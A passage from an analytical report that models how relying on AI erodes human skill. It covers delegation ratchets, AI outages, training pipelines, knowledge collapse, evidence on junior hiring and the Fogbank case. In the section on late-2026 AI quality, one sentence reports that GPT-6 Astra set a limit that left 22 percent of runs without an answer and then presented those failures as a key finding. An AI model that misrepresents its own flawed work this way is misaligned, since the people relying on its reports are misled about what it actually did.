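where c measures how hard she finds it to resist. Suppose she succeeds half the time unaided and 80 percent of the time with AI. The long project pays nothing now, so choosing it costs her 0.25c when there is no AI and 0.64c when AI is available. She pays the higher cost even if she does the long project without the AI. Declining to use AI is therefore worse for her than not having it, and the argument that a worker who chooses for herself can't be made worse off no longer holds.

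The table shows what she does if success on the long project is worth 4 in today's terms. Her *discount factor* is the weight, from 0 to 1, that she gives the next period relative to this one. The cutoff between an impatient and a patient researcher is a discount factor of 0.73 in the first row, 0.80 in the second and 0.79 in the third.

| c | Without AI | With AI, if impatient | With AI, if patient |
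|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long project unaided, becomes skilled | Long project with AI, stays unskilled (*blowing off*) | Long project unaided, becomes skilled |
| 3.7 | Long project unaided, stays unskilled | Long project with AI, stays unskilled | Short project unaided, becomes skilled (*encouragement*) |
| 5 | Long project unaided, becomes skilled | Short project with AI, stays unskilled (*discouragement*) | Short project unaided, becomes skilled (*reversal*) |

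In the blowing-off case, the decision-maker keeps her ambitious project but lets the AI do the work that would have taught her. In the discouragement case, she also gives up the project, because the AI has made quick results so easy to get.

Reversal is stranger, because she changes projects when the AI becomes available even though she doesn't use it. Its availability raises the self-control cost of the long project so much that she does the short one unaided. This requires the cost to rise at an increasing rate as the temptation grows. If the cost were proportional to the reward she passed up, a new temptation would make every unaided project worse by the same amount, and she would have no reason to switch.

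Encouragement is the case in which AI leads to more learning. With c at 3.7 and no AI, a researcher gets 1.075 per period from doing long projects unskilled. If she became skilled, the short project would succeed every time, which would tempt her to give up long projects and get only 1.000, so she prefers to stay unskilled. Once AI is available, the most she can get while using it is 0.832 per period. A patient researcher now works unaided and becomes skilled, but she ends up with 1.000 instead of 1.075. An impatient one chooses to use the AI and gets 0.832, so her own choice leaves her worse off than she would be without it.

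Encouragement depends on the researcher having avoided skill because it would make quick projects too tempting. That may describe some academics, but it seems unlikely to describe a trainee radiologist. The idea that an available shortcut makes unaided work harder seems to apply much more widely. If it is right, an employer would help the trainee more by removing the AI for a day than by asking her not to use it.

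Fudenberg and Levine support their assumption with research on people who use social media more than they want to, and with experiments in which people let AI do their reasoning even when this made their answers worse. Both show that people overuse technology, but neither shows that having AI available makes people worse off when they don't use it, which is the assumption behind reversal and encouragement.

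Even without temptation, patience may not be enough to make learning worthwhile. In one of Fudenberg and Levine's examples, an unaided researcher has a one-in-two chance of being skilled in the next period, whether or not she is skilled now, so over many periods she is skilled about half the time. If she succeeds half the time when unskilled and always when skilled, her average success rate is 75 percent. An AI that succeeds 80 percent of the time is then the better choice, however much she values the future.

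## How the path of AI quality changes the answer

The switching line compares working unaided forever with delegating forever to an AI whose quality (A) never changes. In practice, AI systems improve, fail, become cheaper or more expensive, and sometimes disappear. Each of these changes affects whether people go back to doing the work themselves in a different way.

### Entering AI progress into the model

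The model has to measure price and quality on the same scale. If an AI produces 1.15 times an expert's yearly output and its price is worth 0.05 of that output, its net quality is 1.10. A price rise therefore has the same effect as a drop in quality. Failures need a separate term, because somebody has to do the work when the AI is down.

If the radiologist has to choose permanently, she can replace the AI's changing quality with its discounted average, r∫e^(−rt)A(t)dt. Suppose an AI starts at 0.70, gains 0.05 a year for eight years and then stays at 1.10. At a discount rate (r) of 0.1, its average is 0.98. With a learning rate (λ) of 0.3, the switching line for a trainee at 0.50 is 0.875, so she should delegate. She would have kept the work if the AI had stayed at 0.70.

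The AI's average quality over time misleads an expert who can wait to delegate. If the same AI had a quality of 0.70 today and kept improving until it reached 1.30, its average would be above 1, which suggests delegating now. But she would do better to read the scans herself until the AI catches up with her.

### Four paths

The table is for an expert with λ = 0.3, r = 0.1 and a forgetting rate (φ) of 0.1. The last column shows the discounted output she loses because her skill has faded, counted from the day the AI gets worse or the outages begin. It is measured in years of full-potential output.

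| Path of AI quality | Does a ratchet form? | Cost of faded skill |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps to 0.85 and stays there | No, she never delegates | 0 |
| Rises steadily from 0.70 to 1.10 | No, she delegates once it passes 1 | 0 |
| Five years at 1.10, then 0.95 | Yes | 0.50 |
| Five years at 1.10, then 0.85 or withdrawn | No, she takes the work back | 0.98 |
| 1.10, but down one day in five | No | 0.67 |

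**A jump to a plateau below human potential.** If the AI's quality stops at 0.85, only people with skill below 0.40 should delegate, as in the earlier example. A radiologist whose skill fell to 0.37 during a ten-year career break would leave her scans to the AI, though she would have read them herself before the break. Delegating is still her best choice at her own discount rate. The trainee at 0.50 whose manager made her delegate loses a quarter of a year's full output, discounted at her own rate.

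**Steady improvement past human potential.** Once the AI is better than any human and stays that way, lost skill no longer reduces output. Trainees have a harder decision, because learning lowers their output now and the AI may overtake them before they make up the loss. If the AI stays at 0.70, a trainee at 0.50 gains 1.75 years of full output by learning to work unaided. If the AI improves by 0.025 a year, it moves back ahead of her after eleven years and she gains almost nothing. If it improves by 0.05 a year, she never catches up with it.

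Forecasts can be wrong. Suppose she delegates because she expects the AI to improve by 0.05 a year, but it stalls at 0.90 after four years. Her skill is then 0.34, too low to make going back worthwhile. If she had practised, she would have reached 0.85 and kept the work. In hindsight, practising would have been better, but only by a tenth of a year's output.

Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI improves in jumps or steadily, using more than 17,000 evaluations by workers across over 3,000 text-based tasks. They found little sign of abrupt surges on small sets of tasks and substantial evidence of continuous improvement across many. The second path is therefore a more plausible starting assumption than the first for most office work, although the study doesn't show where the improvement will stop.

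**Improvement followed by a fall.** This is the path that produces a ratchet. After five years of delegating to an AI of quality 1.10, the radiologist's skill is 0.61 and her switching line is at 0.90. If net quality then falls to 0.95, an expert would take the scans back, but she keeps delegating because 0.95 is still above her line.

She loses more from her lost skill when she takes the work back than when she stays with the AI. Her loss is the smaller of the AI's permanent shortfall, (1 − A)/r, and the output she gives up while relearning, (1 − S)/(r + λ), because she stays with the AI only when she loses less by staying. The ratchet therefore limits her own loss, and the worst case for her is a complete withdrawal of the AI, which forces her to relearn. Counting the five good years, she is 0.09 better off overall if quality falls to 0.95, but 0.20 worse off if the AI is withdrawn.

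If she knows about the risk in advance, she should be more reluctant to delegate in the first place. With a yearly withdrawal rate h, delegating pays an expert only if

A > 1 + hφ/[(r + λ)(r + h + φ)]

At a withdrawal rate of 0.1, the AI has to be better than 1.08 instead of 1.00.

A price rise works like the fall in quality to 0.95. An expert would drop the AI when its net quality fell below 1.00, but the radiologist whose skills have gone unused for five years would keep it until net quality fell below 0.90. A sole supplier could therefore charge her an extra tenth of an expert's output every year before losing her. Competition should limit this, and recent prices have fallen. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.2 considerably cheaper than the previous version.

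A change of task can lower human skill as well as AI quality. Suppose a new type of scanner lowers AI quality to 0.88 and every radiologist's skill by a third. An expert's skill falls to 0.67, where she delegates only if AI quality is above 0.92, so she takes the work back. The skill of the radiologist who has delegated for five years falls to 0.40, where the threshold is 0.85, so she keeps delegating.

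Delegating to AI may itself make the AI worse. *The AI Skill Trap* models workers whose heavy use of AI gradually lowers the quality of the human data that AI systems learn from. Each worker benefits immediately from using AI but bears almost none of the harm their own use causes, so workers together use it too much.

**Frequent brief outages.** Outages give the radiologist practice. If the AI is down one day in five, her skill settles at 0.43. Adopting this AI is worth 10.13 to an expert, against 10.00 for working unaided, but her long-run output ends at 0.97, a steady-state loss. She isn't caught in a ratchet, since an expert would also use this AI.

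If the AI is down only one day in twenty, her skill settles at 0.14, yet output stays at 1.05 because she rarely needs that skill. The yearly loss from faded skill is greatest when the AI is down a little over a third of the time, because with fewer outages she needs her skill less often, and with more she gets more practice. These results assume that she works through the outages. If they last only a few minutes, she may wait instead and get no practice.

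*A Simple Model for AI-Induced De-skilling* (Chowdhury, Ding and Nwankwo, 2025) studies people who sometimes have access to AI and have to do the task themselves when they don't. It finds that people should use AI whenever they can for some tasks and never use it for others. Which is better depends on how often the task comes up, how fast skill deteriorates and how often people have access to AI.

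Under the baseline law, too, the better choice can be either to use the AI or to work unaided. Suppose AI is available four days in five. An expert should use an AI of quality 1.10 whenever she can if φ is 0.1, but never if φ is 0.3, because using it would leave her too unskilled on the fifth day. For a complete beginner with an AI of quality 0.85, the better choice depends on how often the task comes up. If it is common enough for λ to be 0.3, learning to work unaided is worth 7.50 and using the AI is worth 7.30, so she should learn. If it is so rare that λ is 0.03, learning is worth 2.31 and using the AI is worth 6.86, so she should use the AI.

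### An improving AI can overtake people who were safe

The radiologist above looks ahead. People who adjust their reliance to observed results are more exposed to AI progress, because the boundary between keeping and losing their skill moves while they are adjusting. Huang and Vishnoi add an equation for AI quality to their model:

dA/dt = ρA(1 − A)

Here ρ sets the speed of progress, and A approaches 1 but never passes it. The other two equations stay the same.

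When forgetting is twice as fast as learning (Δ = 2), a person with a skill of 0.8 can safely delegate up to 62 percent of her cases to an AI of quality 0.5. If she delegates 20 percent and a version of quality 0.8 replaces that AI the next day, her limit falls to 11 percent and she starts heading for the low-skill corner, although neither her skill nor her reliance has changed.

Slow progress can have the same effect. The trainee who started at 0.4 and delegated 20 percent of her cases overtook a fixed AI of quality 0.5 and ended with full skill. If ρ is 0.2, the AI improves from 0.50 to 0.60 in about seven years at λ = 0.3. Her skill then peaks at about 0.49 and declines, because she never catches up with it and keeps delegating more.

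Huang and Vishnoi support this variant with simulations and by treating each moment as if the AI's current quality were permanent. The equations also imply the stronger result that if A keeps approaching 1, everyone who delegates at all will eventually lose her skill. As her lead over the AI shrinks, she has less reason to cut her remaining reliance, and even a little reliance keeps her slightly below full skill, so the AI eventually passes her. This could take centuries for someone who delegates very little, and by then the AI's output would be almost as good as hers, so cases where the AI passes people early matter much more.

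### When the AI's output depends on its user

Some AI systems produce better work for people who know what to ask for. Huang and Vishnoi represent this by replacing the AI's quality, A, with wS + (1 − w)A, where S is the user's skill and w is the weight on it. With w at 0.5, someone with a skill of 0.2 gets work of quality 0.35 from an AI of quality 0.5. Beginners therefore see less benefit from delegating, so they can start by delegating a larger share of their cases and still end up skilled. For skilled people, the largest safe starting share can fall, because they get more out of the AI and take their cases back more slowly.

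A person who ends up without skill also loses more. If she delegates everything to an AI of quality 0.5, she eventually gets 0.25 from it instead of 0.50, because she no longer contributes anything. She keeps delegating because she would get nothing on her own.

A person who looks ahead takes this decline into account. On the switching line, the AI quality at which an expert delegates is 0.10 higher than the quality at which someone takes work back after five years away. If w is 0.25, the gap shrinks to 0.07. It disappears when

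w = (r + φ)/(r + λ)

which is 0.5 at the rates used here. Above that value, skilled people are the readier to delegate, and losing skill becomes a reason to go back. Ratchets are therefore a bigger danger with AI systems that work well for anyone than with those that need an expert user.

### Capability, reliability and who gets the practice

So far, the radiologist or her manager has made the choice for one job. Singh and colleagues ask which workers an employer will keep in practice when the AI is better than all of them but sometimes fails. Their model has two periods. The employer sets each worker's *engagement* (h), the share of the workflow that goes through her. With A as the AI's capability and p as its probability of failure, output is

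A + δh(S − A) when the AI works, and S when it fails

where δ measures how much her involvement changes the result. Since S is below A, engaging her always lowers output today. Over one period, her skill changes by

(1 − p)(A − S)[h(ℓp + e) − e]

where ℓ is the strength of learning and e the strength of erosion. Her skill holds steady when h equals e/(ℓp + e). With ℓ at 0.5 and e at 0.3, as in one of their examples, she needs an engagement of 57 percent if the AI fails 45 percent of the time, and 97 percent if it fails 2 percent of the time. This is Bainbridge's point about reliable systems, put as a formula.

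A single employer whose workers can't leave wants their skill only as a fallback. It picks a target skill level and gives each worker just enough engagement to reach it. In the same example, the AI's capability is 0.5 and its failure rate falls from 45 percent in the first period to 35 percent in the second. The target is about 0.25. The employer fully engages workers with skill below 0.22 and doesn't engage those above 0.29 at all. The least skilled get the most practice because they improve fastest and because, in the model, wages rise more slowly at low skill levels.

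If the second-period failure rate is 30 percent instead of 35, the employer engages nobody. But a more capable AI that fails just as often does not change how much practice the employer provides, because workers' skill matters only when the AI is down. Treating AI progress as a single number would hide this difference. The example also suggests that the need for a fallback is a weak protection for skill, because many employers would not tolerate an AI that fails a third of the time.

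**Two employers.** When workers can move between two identical firms that pay the same market wage, the firms can't compete on pay, so they compete on how much skill their jobs build. Practice then shifts towards the most skilled of the workers who are still below the AI. Giving them practice reduces output only slightly, because they are nearly as good as the AI. They also value extra skill most, because wages rise more and more steeply with skill. But their higher wages reduce the profit on each of them, so in some cases slightly less skilled workers get the most practice.

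This reversal happens only if workers care enough about skill when choosing a job. If they care little, each firm mostly loses its investment to the other, and both provide less practice than a single employer would. In another example, one firm trains its workers fully and the other not at all. The second earns more per worker (7.73 against 7.47) because it can hire people the first has trained.

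Mobility also changes the effect of AI progress. A more capable AI now leads to more practice, because workers in the model learn more when the AI is further ahead of them. The effect of reliability depends on the learning term, which contains p(1 − p) because Singh and colleagues assume that people need both a working AI to learn from and failures to practise on. Learning is therefore fastest when the AI fails half the time, and in their example engagement also peaks near that point.

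The peak weakens or disappears if people learn only from the AI or only from its failures. Even if the assumption is right, most firms would deploy only an AI that fails far less than half the time. For AIs that fail a few percent of the time, the model usually predicts that greater reliability reduces practice, with or without mobility.

### Where AI quality stood in late 2026

On some narrow judgments, such as finding cancers on mammograms, AI already does better than a typical human reader. Professional work that requires open-ended judgment was still mostly below that level in late 2026. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics. None met the standard it expects of employees on any task, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

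*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that, in an earlier round, the two leading models met 65 percent of the criteria for human work and did better on clearly defined tasks than on those involving judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. However, Epoch dropped one basic charting task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

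AI quality is also rising quickly. The Remote Labor Index is a set of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, as described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best AI matched or beat the professional on 2.5 percent of projects at first and 16.1 percent eight months later, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

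### Why a benchmark score is a poor value for A

GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and 65 percent on Epoch's work tasks. If A is 0.98, a radiologist-like professional who has been away for five years should keep delegating. If A is 0.65, with λ = 0.3 and r = 0.1, even a complete beginner should learn to do the work herself. The choice of test would therefore determine whether to delegate before anyone measured forgetting or relearning.

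Neither score measures A, because neither comes from the person's own cases. Hong and colleagues point out that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work behind the 65 percent. Such work could be worth most of an employee's output or none of it, depending on how long it takes to fix.

Benchmark tasks also tend to be easier to hand over than real ones. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed three benchmarks of paid digital work, including the Remote Labor Index, and concluded that the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not imply that AI could do the whole job. Hong and colleagues add that developers sometimes train models for the test, and that many benchmarks compare AI with earlier AI rather than with people.

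Benchmark scores also leave out cost. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) notes that many tasks already can't justify the price of Fable 5.2, so the model with the best score may not have the highest net quality for a given job.

An average can also hide large differences between tasks. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes a model that often works at an expert's level but does much worse than people at important parts of many tasks. A modeller should therefore measure A separately for each kind of task by having the AI and skilled people do the same cases and grading both by the same standard.

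If the freelance results applied to one person's work, she could hand over the 16 percent of projects on which the AI is at least as good as a professional and keep the rest. If all the projects exercised the same skill, that skill would settle at 0.94 under the baseline law. If the model instead used a single average A for every project, she would keep them all when A was below the switching line. When A was above it, she would hand them all over and eventually lose the skill.

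## From one worker to a whole profession

A radiologist who stops delegating can recover her skill as long as cases keep arriving and colleagues can correct her. A whole profession has to provide this practice and correction itself. If all its members delegate for long enough, the people who could correct beginners retire, and employers may have stopped offering the junior posts in which beginners learn.

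### Why a group can lose what each member could relearn

Suppose a novice needs 7.7 years to reach a skill of 0.90, as under the baseline law with λ at 0.3, but can learn only from an expert. Experts retire at 5 percent a year, and each can teach two novices at a time. During one round of training, about a third of the experts retire and two novices qualify for each original expert. The number of experts therefore grows by a factor of about 2.7. A profession that has shrunk to a tenth its former size needs about 18 years to recover, and one that has shrunk to a hundredth needs 36. A profession with no experts left never recovers, however quickly its novices could learn.

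Under these assumptions, the number of experts falls whenever they train fewer than about one novice per three experts in each round, even if nobody forgets anything.

The calculation is too pessimistic if novices can learn from textbooks, old cases or an AI tutor. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) accepts that AI could teach beginners well, but argues that the products most students use just give them answers. Its evidence for this is one professor's experience with students.

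### How juniors pay for their training

Employers who train beginners risk losing them to rivals, a problem described by Becker. Employers have long dealt with this by giving beginners work that earns the employer money while they learn. According to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, a law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's review of contracts. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm can no longer recover its training costs this way.

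Garicano and Rayo (2025) model this bargain in *Training in the Age of AI*. The trainee has no money and cannot credibly promise to pay later, so she works in exchange for training, and the expert teaches her slowly to keep her working.

A simplified version shows how the sums work. Suppose she earns nothing until she finishes after T years, and then produces Y a year on her own. She could leave at any time and live off what she already knows, so she stays only if finishing is worth at least as much. The expert can therefore hold her skill back only so far. It has to start at e^(−rT) of its final level and grow at the discount rate r. Discounted to the first day, her work is worth this much to the expert:

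T × Y × e^(−rT)

The best choice of T is 1/r, or ten years at a discount rate of 0.1. The trainee then starts at 1/e of full output, about 37 percent.

AI interferes if it can already do what she would do at that level. Let B be the output of a novice who knows just enough to do better than AI. If Y/B is above e (about 2.72), she starts above B anyway, and training is at least as profitable as before. If Y/B is lower, she has to start at B, so training lasts only ln(Y/B)/r years and the expert's gain is B × ln(Y/B)/r.

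With Y at 1 and r at 0.1, the expert gains 3.7 years of full output from a trainee before AI. The gain falls to 3.1 years if B is 0.6 and to 0.9 years if B is 0.9. A firm that spends a year's output on recruiting and supervising each trainee would still take one on if B is 0.6, but not if B is 0.9. AI can also make trained people more productive. If it doubled Y while B was 0.6, the gain would be 7.4 years, twice the gain before AI.

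A ratio below e is therefore a warning, but training may still be worthwhile. Rayo suggests in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) that a company could estimate the ratio by comparing the output of a highly trained person using AI with the output of AI alone.

In that model, a trainee who could borrow money might preserve the bargain by paying for her own training. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that no single trainee or firm can solve. Workers in its model learn from the tasks that firms leave to people, and the skill they gain is useful throughout the industry. Each firm is too small to affect how much the industry learns, so it ignores that learning when it decides what to automate. No worker can accept a pay cut large enough to change a firm's decision.

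When learning on the job is important enough, the same technology at the same price can lead to either of two long-run states. In one, firms automate little, and workers learn quickly and become skilled managers, who create new tasks for the next generation. In the other, firms automate most or all entry-level work, and people learn little or nothing. Cheaper AI improves the first state and worsens the second. Firms earn about the same profit in both, so they have little reason to push for the better one.

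People in the worse state could still learn if they had the tasks, so the loss could be reversed, although it never is. Many firms would have to act at once to reverse it. Afrouzi and colleagues propose taxing the profits from automating tasks and subsidising spending on creating new ones. A general tax on AI could backfire, because managers also use AI to create tasks.

### Learning from weaker teachers

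Juniors can all keep their jobs and still learn less. In the model by Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, people are novices for one period and experts for the next, and each novice ends up exactly as skilled as the expert she worked for. There are as many novices as experts. If every working expert needs n novices, only the best 1/n of experts can work, and they pass on their skill n times over. In the long run, output grows each period by a factor of

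n^θ

where θ, between 0 and 1, is higher when the best experts are much better than the rest.

When AI takes over some of the novices' tasks, n falls. In Ide's illustration, it drops from 1.7 to 1.2, with θ at 0.5. The share of experts who take on novices rises from 59 to 83 percent, so more novices learn from mediocre experts. Output rises by 68 percent at first, because the machines outperform novices and more experts can work. But growth slows from 30 to 10 percent per period, and after three periods output is slightly lower than it would have been without the automation. Judging by Ide's discount factor, a period seems to be ten years, so the reversal would come after thirty years.

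Novices would pay to work for better experts, but they can't borrow against future earnings and their wages can't fall below zero. The best experts therefore use automation to replace training places that would have been worth more to the next generation than the automation is worth now.

Ide doesn't examine what would happen if firms later dropped the new automation, but the equations imply that growth would return to its old rate from a lower starting point. If firms dropped the automation after three periods, output would stay about 41 percent below its original path forever, because the best experts could not take on more novices than before to make up the loss.

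The result depends on experts not using the time they save to run more projects. If they did, the best of them might take on more novices than before, and growth would speed up. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, but acknowledges that the evidence doesn't yet show which employers and mentors the displaced juniors end up with.

### Shared knowledge that can collapse

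A doctor needs general knowledge of diseases as well as the details of her patient's case. General knowledge comes partly from many doctors working out their own cases. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) argue that when AI supplies advice on the details, each person makes less effort to learn and so adds less to what everyone knows.

Let K be the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely people can estimate something that keeps changing. From one period to the next, it follows

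K(next) = 1 / [σ² + 1/(K + gE)]

where E is everyone's total effort, g is how much general knowledge each unit of effort adds, and σ² is how fast the world changes. Details are useless without general knowledge in this model, so people have less reason to make an effort when K is low.

Whether knowledge can collapse depends on how strongly people's effort responds to the private reward for it. When K is already small and halves again, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter, while the reward falls by about 29 percent. If effort has an *elasticity* of 2, meaning that a 1 percent fall in the reward reduces effort by about 2 percent, effort halves, which is still more than enough for K to recover. With an elasticity of 6, effort falls to an eighth, and K keeps falling. The dividing line is an elasticity of 4, at which effort falls to exactly the quarter needed.

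When the elasticity is above 4, a community's knowledge has a tipping point. Communities that start above it keep most of their knowledge, while those that start below it eventually lose all of it. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy knowledge collapses whatever its starting level. When the elasticity is below 4, better AI still reduces general knowledge but can't destroy it.

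This loss is harder to undo than a ratchet, because knowledge can keep shrinking even after everybody stops using AI. This happens when the elasticity is above 4, which creates a tipping point even without AI, and K is below that point. The MIT Stone Center summarises the resulting policy as a temporary moratorium on AI that gives such advice, to rebuild public knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. The model implies that the moratorium would come too late for a community already below the no-AI tipping point.

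*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) points out that nobody has measured the elasticity. An elasticity of 4 would be a very strong response. Studies of individual workers usually find that hours respond to pay with an elasticity below 1, though effort to learn may behave differently. Compulsory training would also prevent a complete collapse, because people would add something to general knowledge whatever their incentives.

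*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* also objects to the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves cite AI's part in designing new proteins. In an extension where AI adds general knowledge, the worst outcome is a low level of knowledge instead of none. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model has no overlapping generations. Older people who remember how to do things would slow a collapse, but would prevent it only if they taught someone before they died.

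The best-known evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. *The Capability Transfer* reports that the site received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014 and about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline began before chatbots and sped up after they arrived. The decline shows that people stopped contributing to a shared store of knowledge, but somebody may already have answered many of the missing questions.

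### A firm that runs short of seniors

*The Capability Transfer*, a working paper by Ina Catrinescu, extends Caosun and Aral's one-worker model to a firm with juniors and seniors. Its main assumption is that AI's ability at a kind of work comes from people who practise that work unaided, and that using AI for it displaces this practice. Seniors have a skill of at least 0.90. Juniors reach that level only by practising, without AI, on work that AI can't yet do reliably.

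The *pipeline* is the rate at which juniors become seniors, relative to 2022. It is the product of three ratios. In the 2035 baseline, the firm has 96 percent as many juniors as in 2022, they do 43 percent of their work unaided, and there is 87 percent as much work that AI can't do, so the pipeline is 0.96 × 0.43 × 0.87, or 0.36.

With H as the number of seniors relative to 2022 and P as the pipeline, the number of seniors changes each year by

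0.05 × (P − H) − 0.2 × (any surplus of seniors)

The first term covers promotion and retirement, and the second covers seniors the firm lets go because it no longer needs them. AI makes seniors more productive, so the firm eventually needs only about three-quarters as many as in 2022, but the pipeline can sustain only 37 percent. The firm starts with a surplus, which hides the problem until 2032, when the number of seniors falls below what the firm needs.

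The firm's *rebuild time* is how long an average junior would need to practise unaided to become a senior. Catrinescu calculates it from the baseline law, with λ = 0.2. The average junior's skill falls from 0.73 in 2022 to 0.39 in 2035, so the rebuild time rises from 4.9 to 9.0 years.

That calculation leaves out teachers, so a firm with no seniors could develop new ones as fast as a firm with plenty. In the model, then, the firm could reverse the loss but chooses not to. Its wage bill in 2035 is 21 percent lower than in 2022, while the shortage of seniors reduces its output by 1.5 percent. If juniors could learn only from seniors, waiting would be much more dangerous.

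| Change to the baseline | Pipeline in 2035 | Output lost in 2035 | Output lost in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 1.5% | 9.1% |
| AI is less productive | 0.52 | 0.4% | 4.7% |
| AI is more productive | 0.11 | 4.6% | 19.9% |
| AI takes over judgment work twice as fast | 0.34 | 0.2% | 7.1% |
| Less of the judgment work is specific to the firm | 0.34 | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Juniors do a fifth of the work AI can't do, unaided | 0.59 | 4.1% | 4.7% |

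Nobody has measured the rate at which AI takes over work that now requires judgment. Catrinescu assumes 10 percent a year for work that is similar across firms, and no takeover of work specific to this firm. The year 2032 is therefore illustrative, and would change with a different rate. The thin pipeline is less sensitive to this rate, because most of the decline comes from juniors delegating more than half of their work. If they delegated none, the pipeline would be at 0.98.

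The last row of the table shows how much output the firm loses if it keeps the pipeline open. Because juniors make mistakes on hard work, the firm loses more in 2035 than it would have lost from the shortage, but about half as much in 2050. A manager judged over three years would not choose to keep the pipeline open.

The model also assumes that wages and demand are fixed, that every senior stays at full skill, and that the firm can't hire seniors from elsewhere. The last assumption is reasonable if all firms behave the same way, but a single firm could escape the shortage by paying more than its rivals.

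### Young workers in exposed occupations

If firms are cutting entry-level hiring in a profession, employment should fall first among young workers. The best-known figures come from American payroll records studied by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. *The Capability Transfer* reports the latest version of these figures, which covers November 2022 to June 2026. In the occupations most exposed to generative AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

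Part of the gap comes from growth in less exposed occupations. Young people's employment rose by 10 percent there and fell by 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations. The decline came from reduced hiring, with little change in pay, and was concentrated where AI does tasks instead of helping people do them. Ide cites a separate study by Hosseini and Lichtinger, which found that firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9 percent relative to other firms and left senior employment unchanged.

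The main competing explanation is the business cycle. The European Central Bank attributes the weak job market for young workers in the euro area to cyclical cooling, and the OECD found that the role of language models "appears to be limited". Firms usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, so a slump in technology and office work could also produce a gap between young and experienced workers. Both American studies controlled for several such influences, so the cycle is a less convincing explanation for the whole gap.

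Other research has found smaller effects or none. Johnston and Makridis, cited by Ide, found that young workers gained jobs and pay as AI spread, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the data were too coarse. Humlum and Vestergaard found that many people in Denmark used chatbots at work but that their earnings hardly changed. De Souza found that AI in Brazil displaced young people from administrative jobs but helped them in production jobs.

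The payroll evidence makes it fairly likely that AI has reduced junior hiring in some American occupations, but it doesn't show that those occupations will run out of experts. If a profession's intake stayed 11 percent smaller for the length of a career, it would end up with about 11 percent fewer experts, which would be a shortage only if the need for them fell by less. Some employers are also increasing junior hiring. IBM announced that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly to secure its supply of senior staff.

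### How the United States relearned to make Fogbank

Fogbank is a classified material in the American W76 nuclear warhead. A plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until 1989. When the government later decided to refurbish the warheads, it needed more. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Trouble with Fogbank delayed the refurbishment programme by at least a year and added $69 million to its cost.

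Poor records and departed staff only partly explain why Fogbank was hard to remake. In *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009), Los Alamos National Laboratory explained that engineers followed the old process as closely as they could and still got a faulty product. They eventually found that one of the original ingredients had contained an essential impurity, which modern purification removed. The people who first made Fogbank had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have told their successors what was missing even if they had all stayed.

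Production resumed nearly two decades after it had stopped, so the loss was reversible for an organisation that could spend whatever it took. The engineers could also judge new batches against the good Fogbank still in the old warheads, a standard that many professions would lack.

Old cases with known outcomes could help a profession rebuild judgment it has lost. A hospital that had kept its mammograms, along with records of which women later developed cancer, could train and test new readers even if every experienced one had gone. The new readers would learn more slowly than they would from a colleague, but they would find out when they were wrong. Much managerial judgment leaves no such record, because nobody notes what would have happened if the manager had decided differently. Such skills are the most likely to be lost for good once the last people who have them retire.

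## Estimating forgetting and relearning from work without AI

Most of the examples so far have used a learning rate (λ) of 0.3 and a forgetting rate (φ) of 0.1, chosen for illustration. Better values have to come mainly from older research on factories that cut production and on people who spent time away from their jobs. Little of that research measured judgment, and hardly any reported a rate in the form the baseline law needs.

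### Converting a result into a yearly rate

Suppose people keep a fraction R of a skill after t years without practice. Under the baseline law, R equals e^(−φt), so

φ = −ln(R)/t

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, studied American shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War. They estimated that a yard kept about 75 percent of its production experience from one month to the next. Measured per year, φ is therefore −12 × ln(0.75), or 3.45. A yard that stopped work for a year would keep e^(−3.45), or about 3 percent, of its experience.

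The learning rate, λ, can be estimated from how quickly practice closes the gap between skill and potential. If a fraction G of the gap remains after t years of unaided practice, λ is −ln(G)/t. American radiologists, for example, spend four years in specialist training. If training takes them from no skill to 70% of their potential, λ is 0.30 per year, and if it takes them to 90%, λ is 0.58 per year. These estimates are rough because nobody has measured radiologists' skill as a fraction of their potential.

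Many studies report a loss in wages or in standard deviations of a test score. Converting either into φ requires knowing how much skill people had to lose, in the same units. Extrapolating a yearly rate from a gap of a few days assumes exponential forgetting, which probably overstates the yearly loss if forgetting slows down with time.

### Shipyards, aircraft and cars

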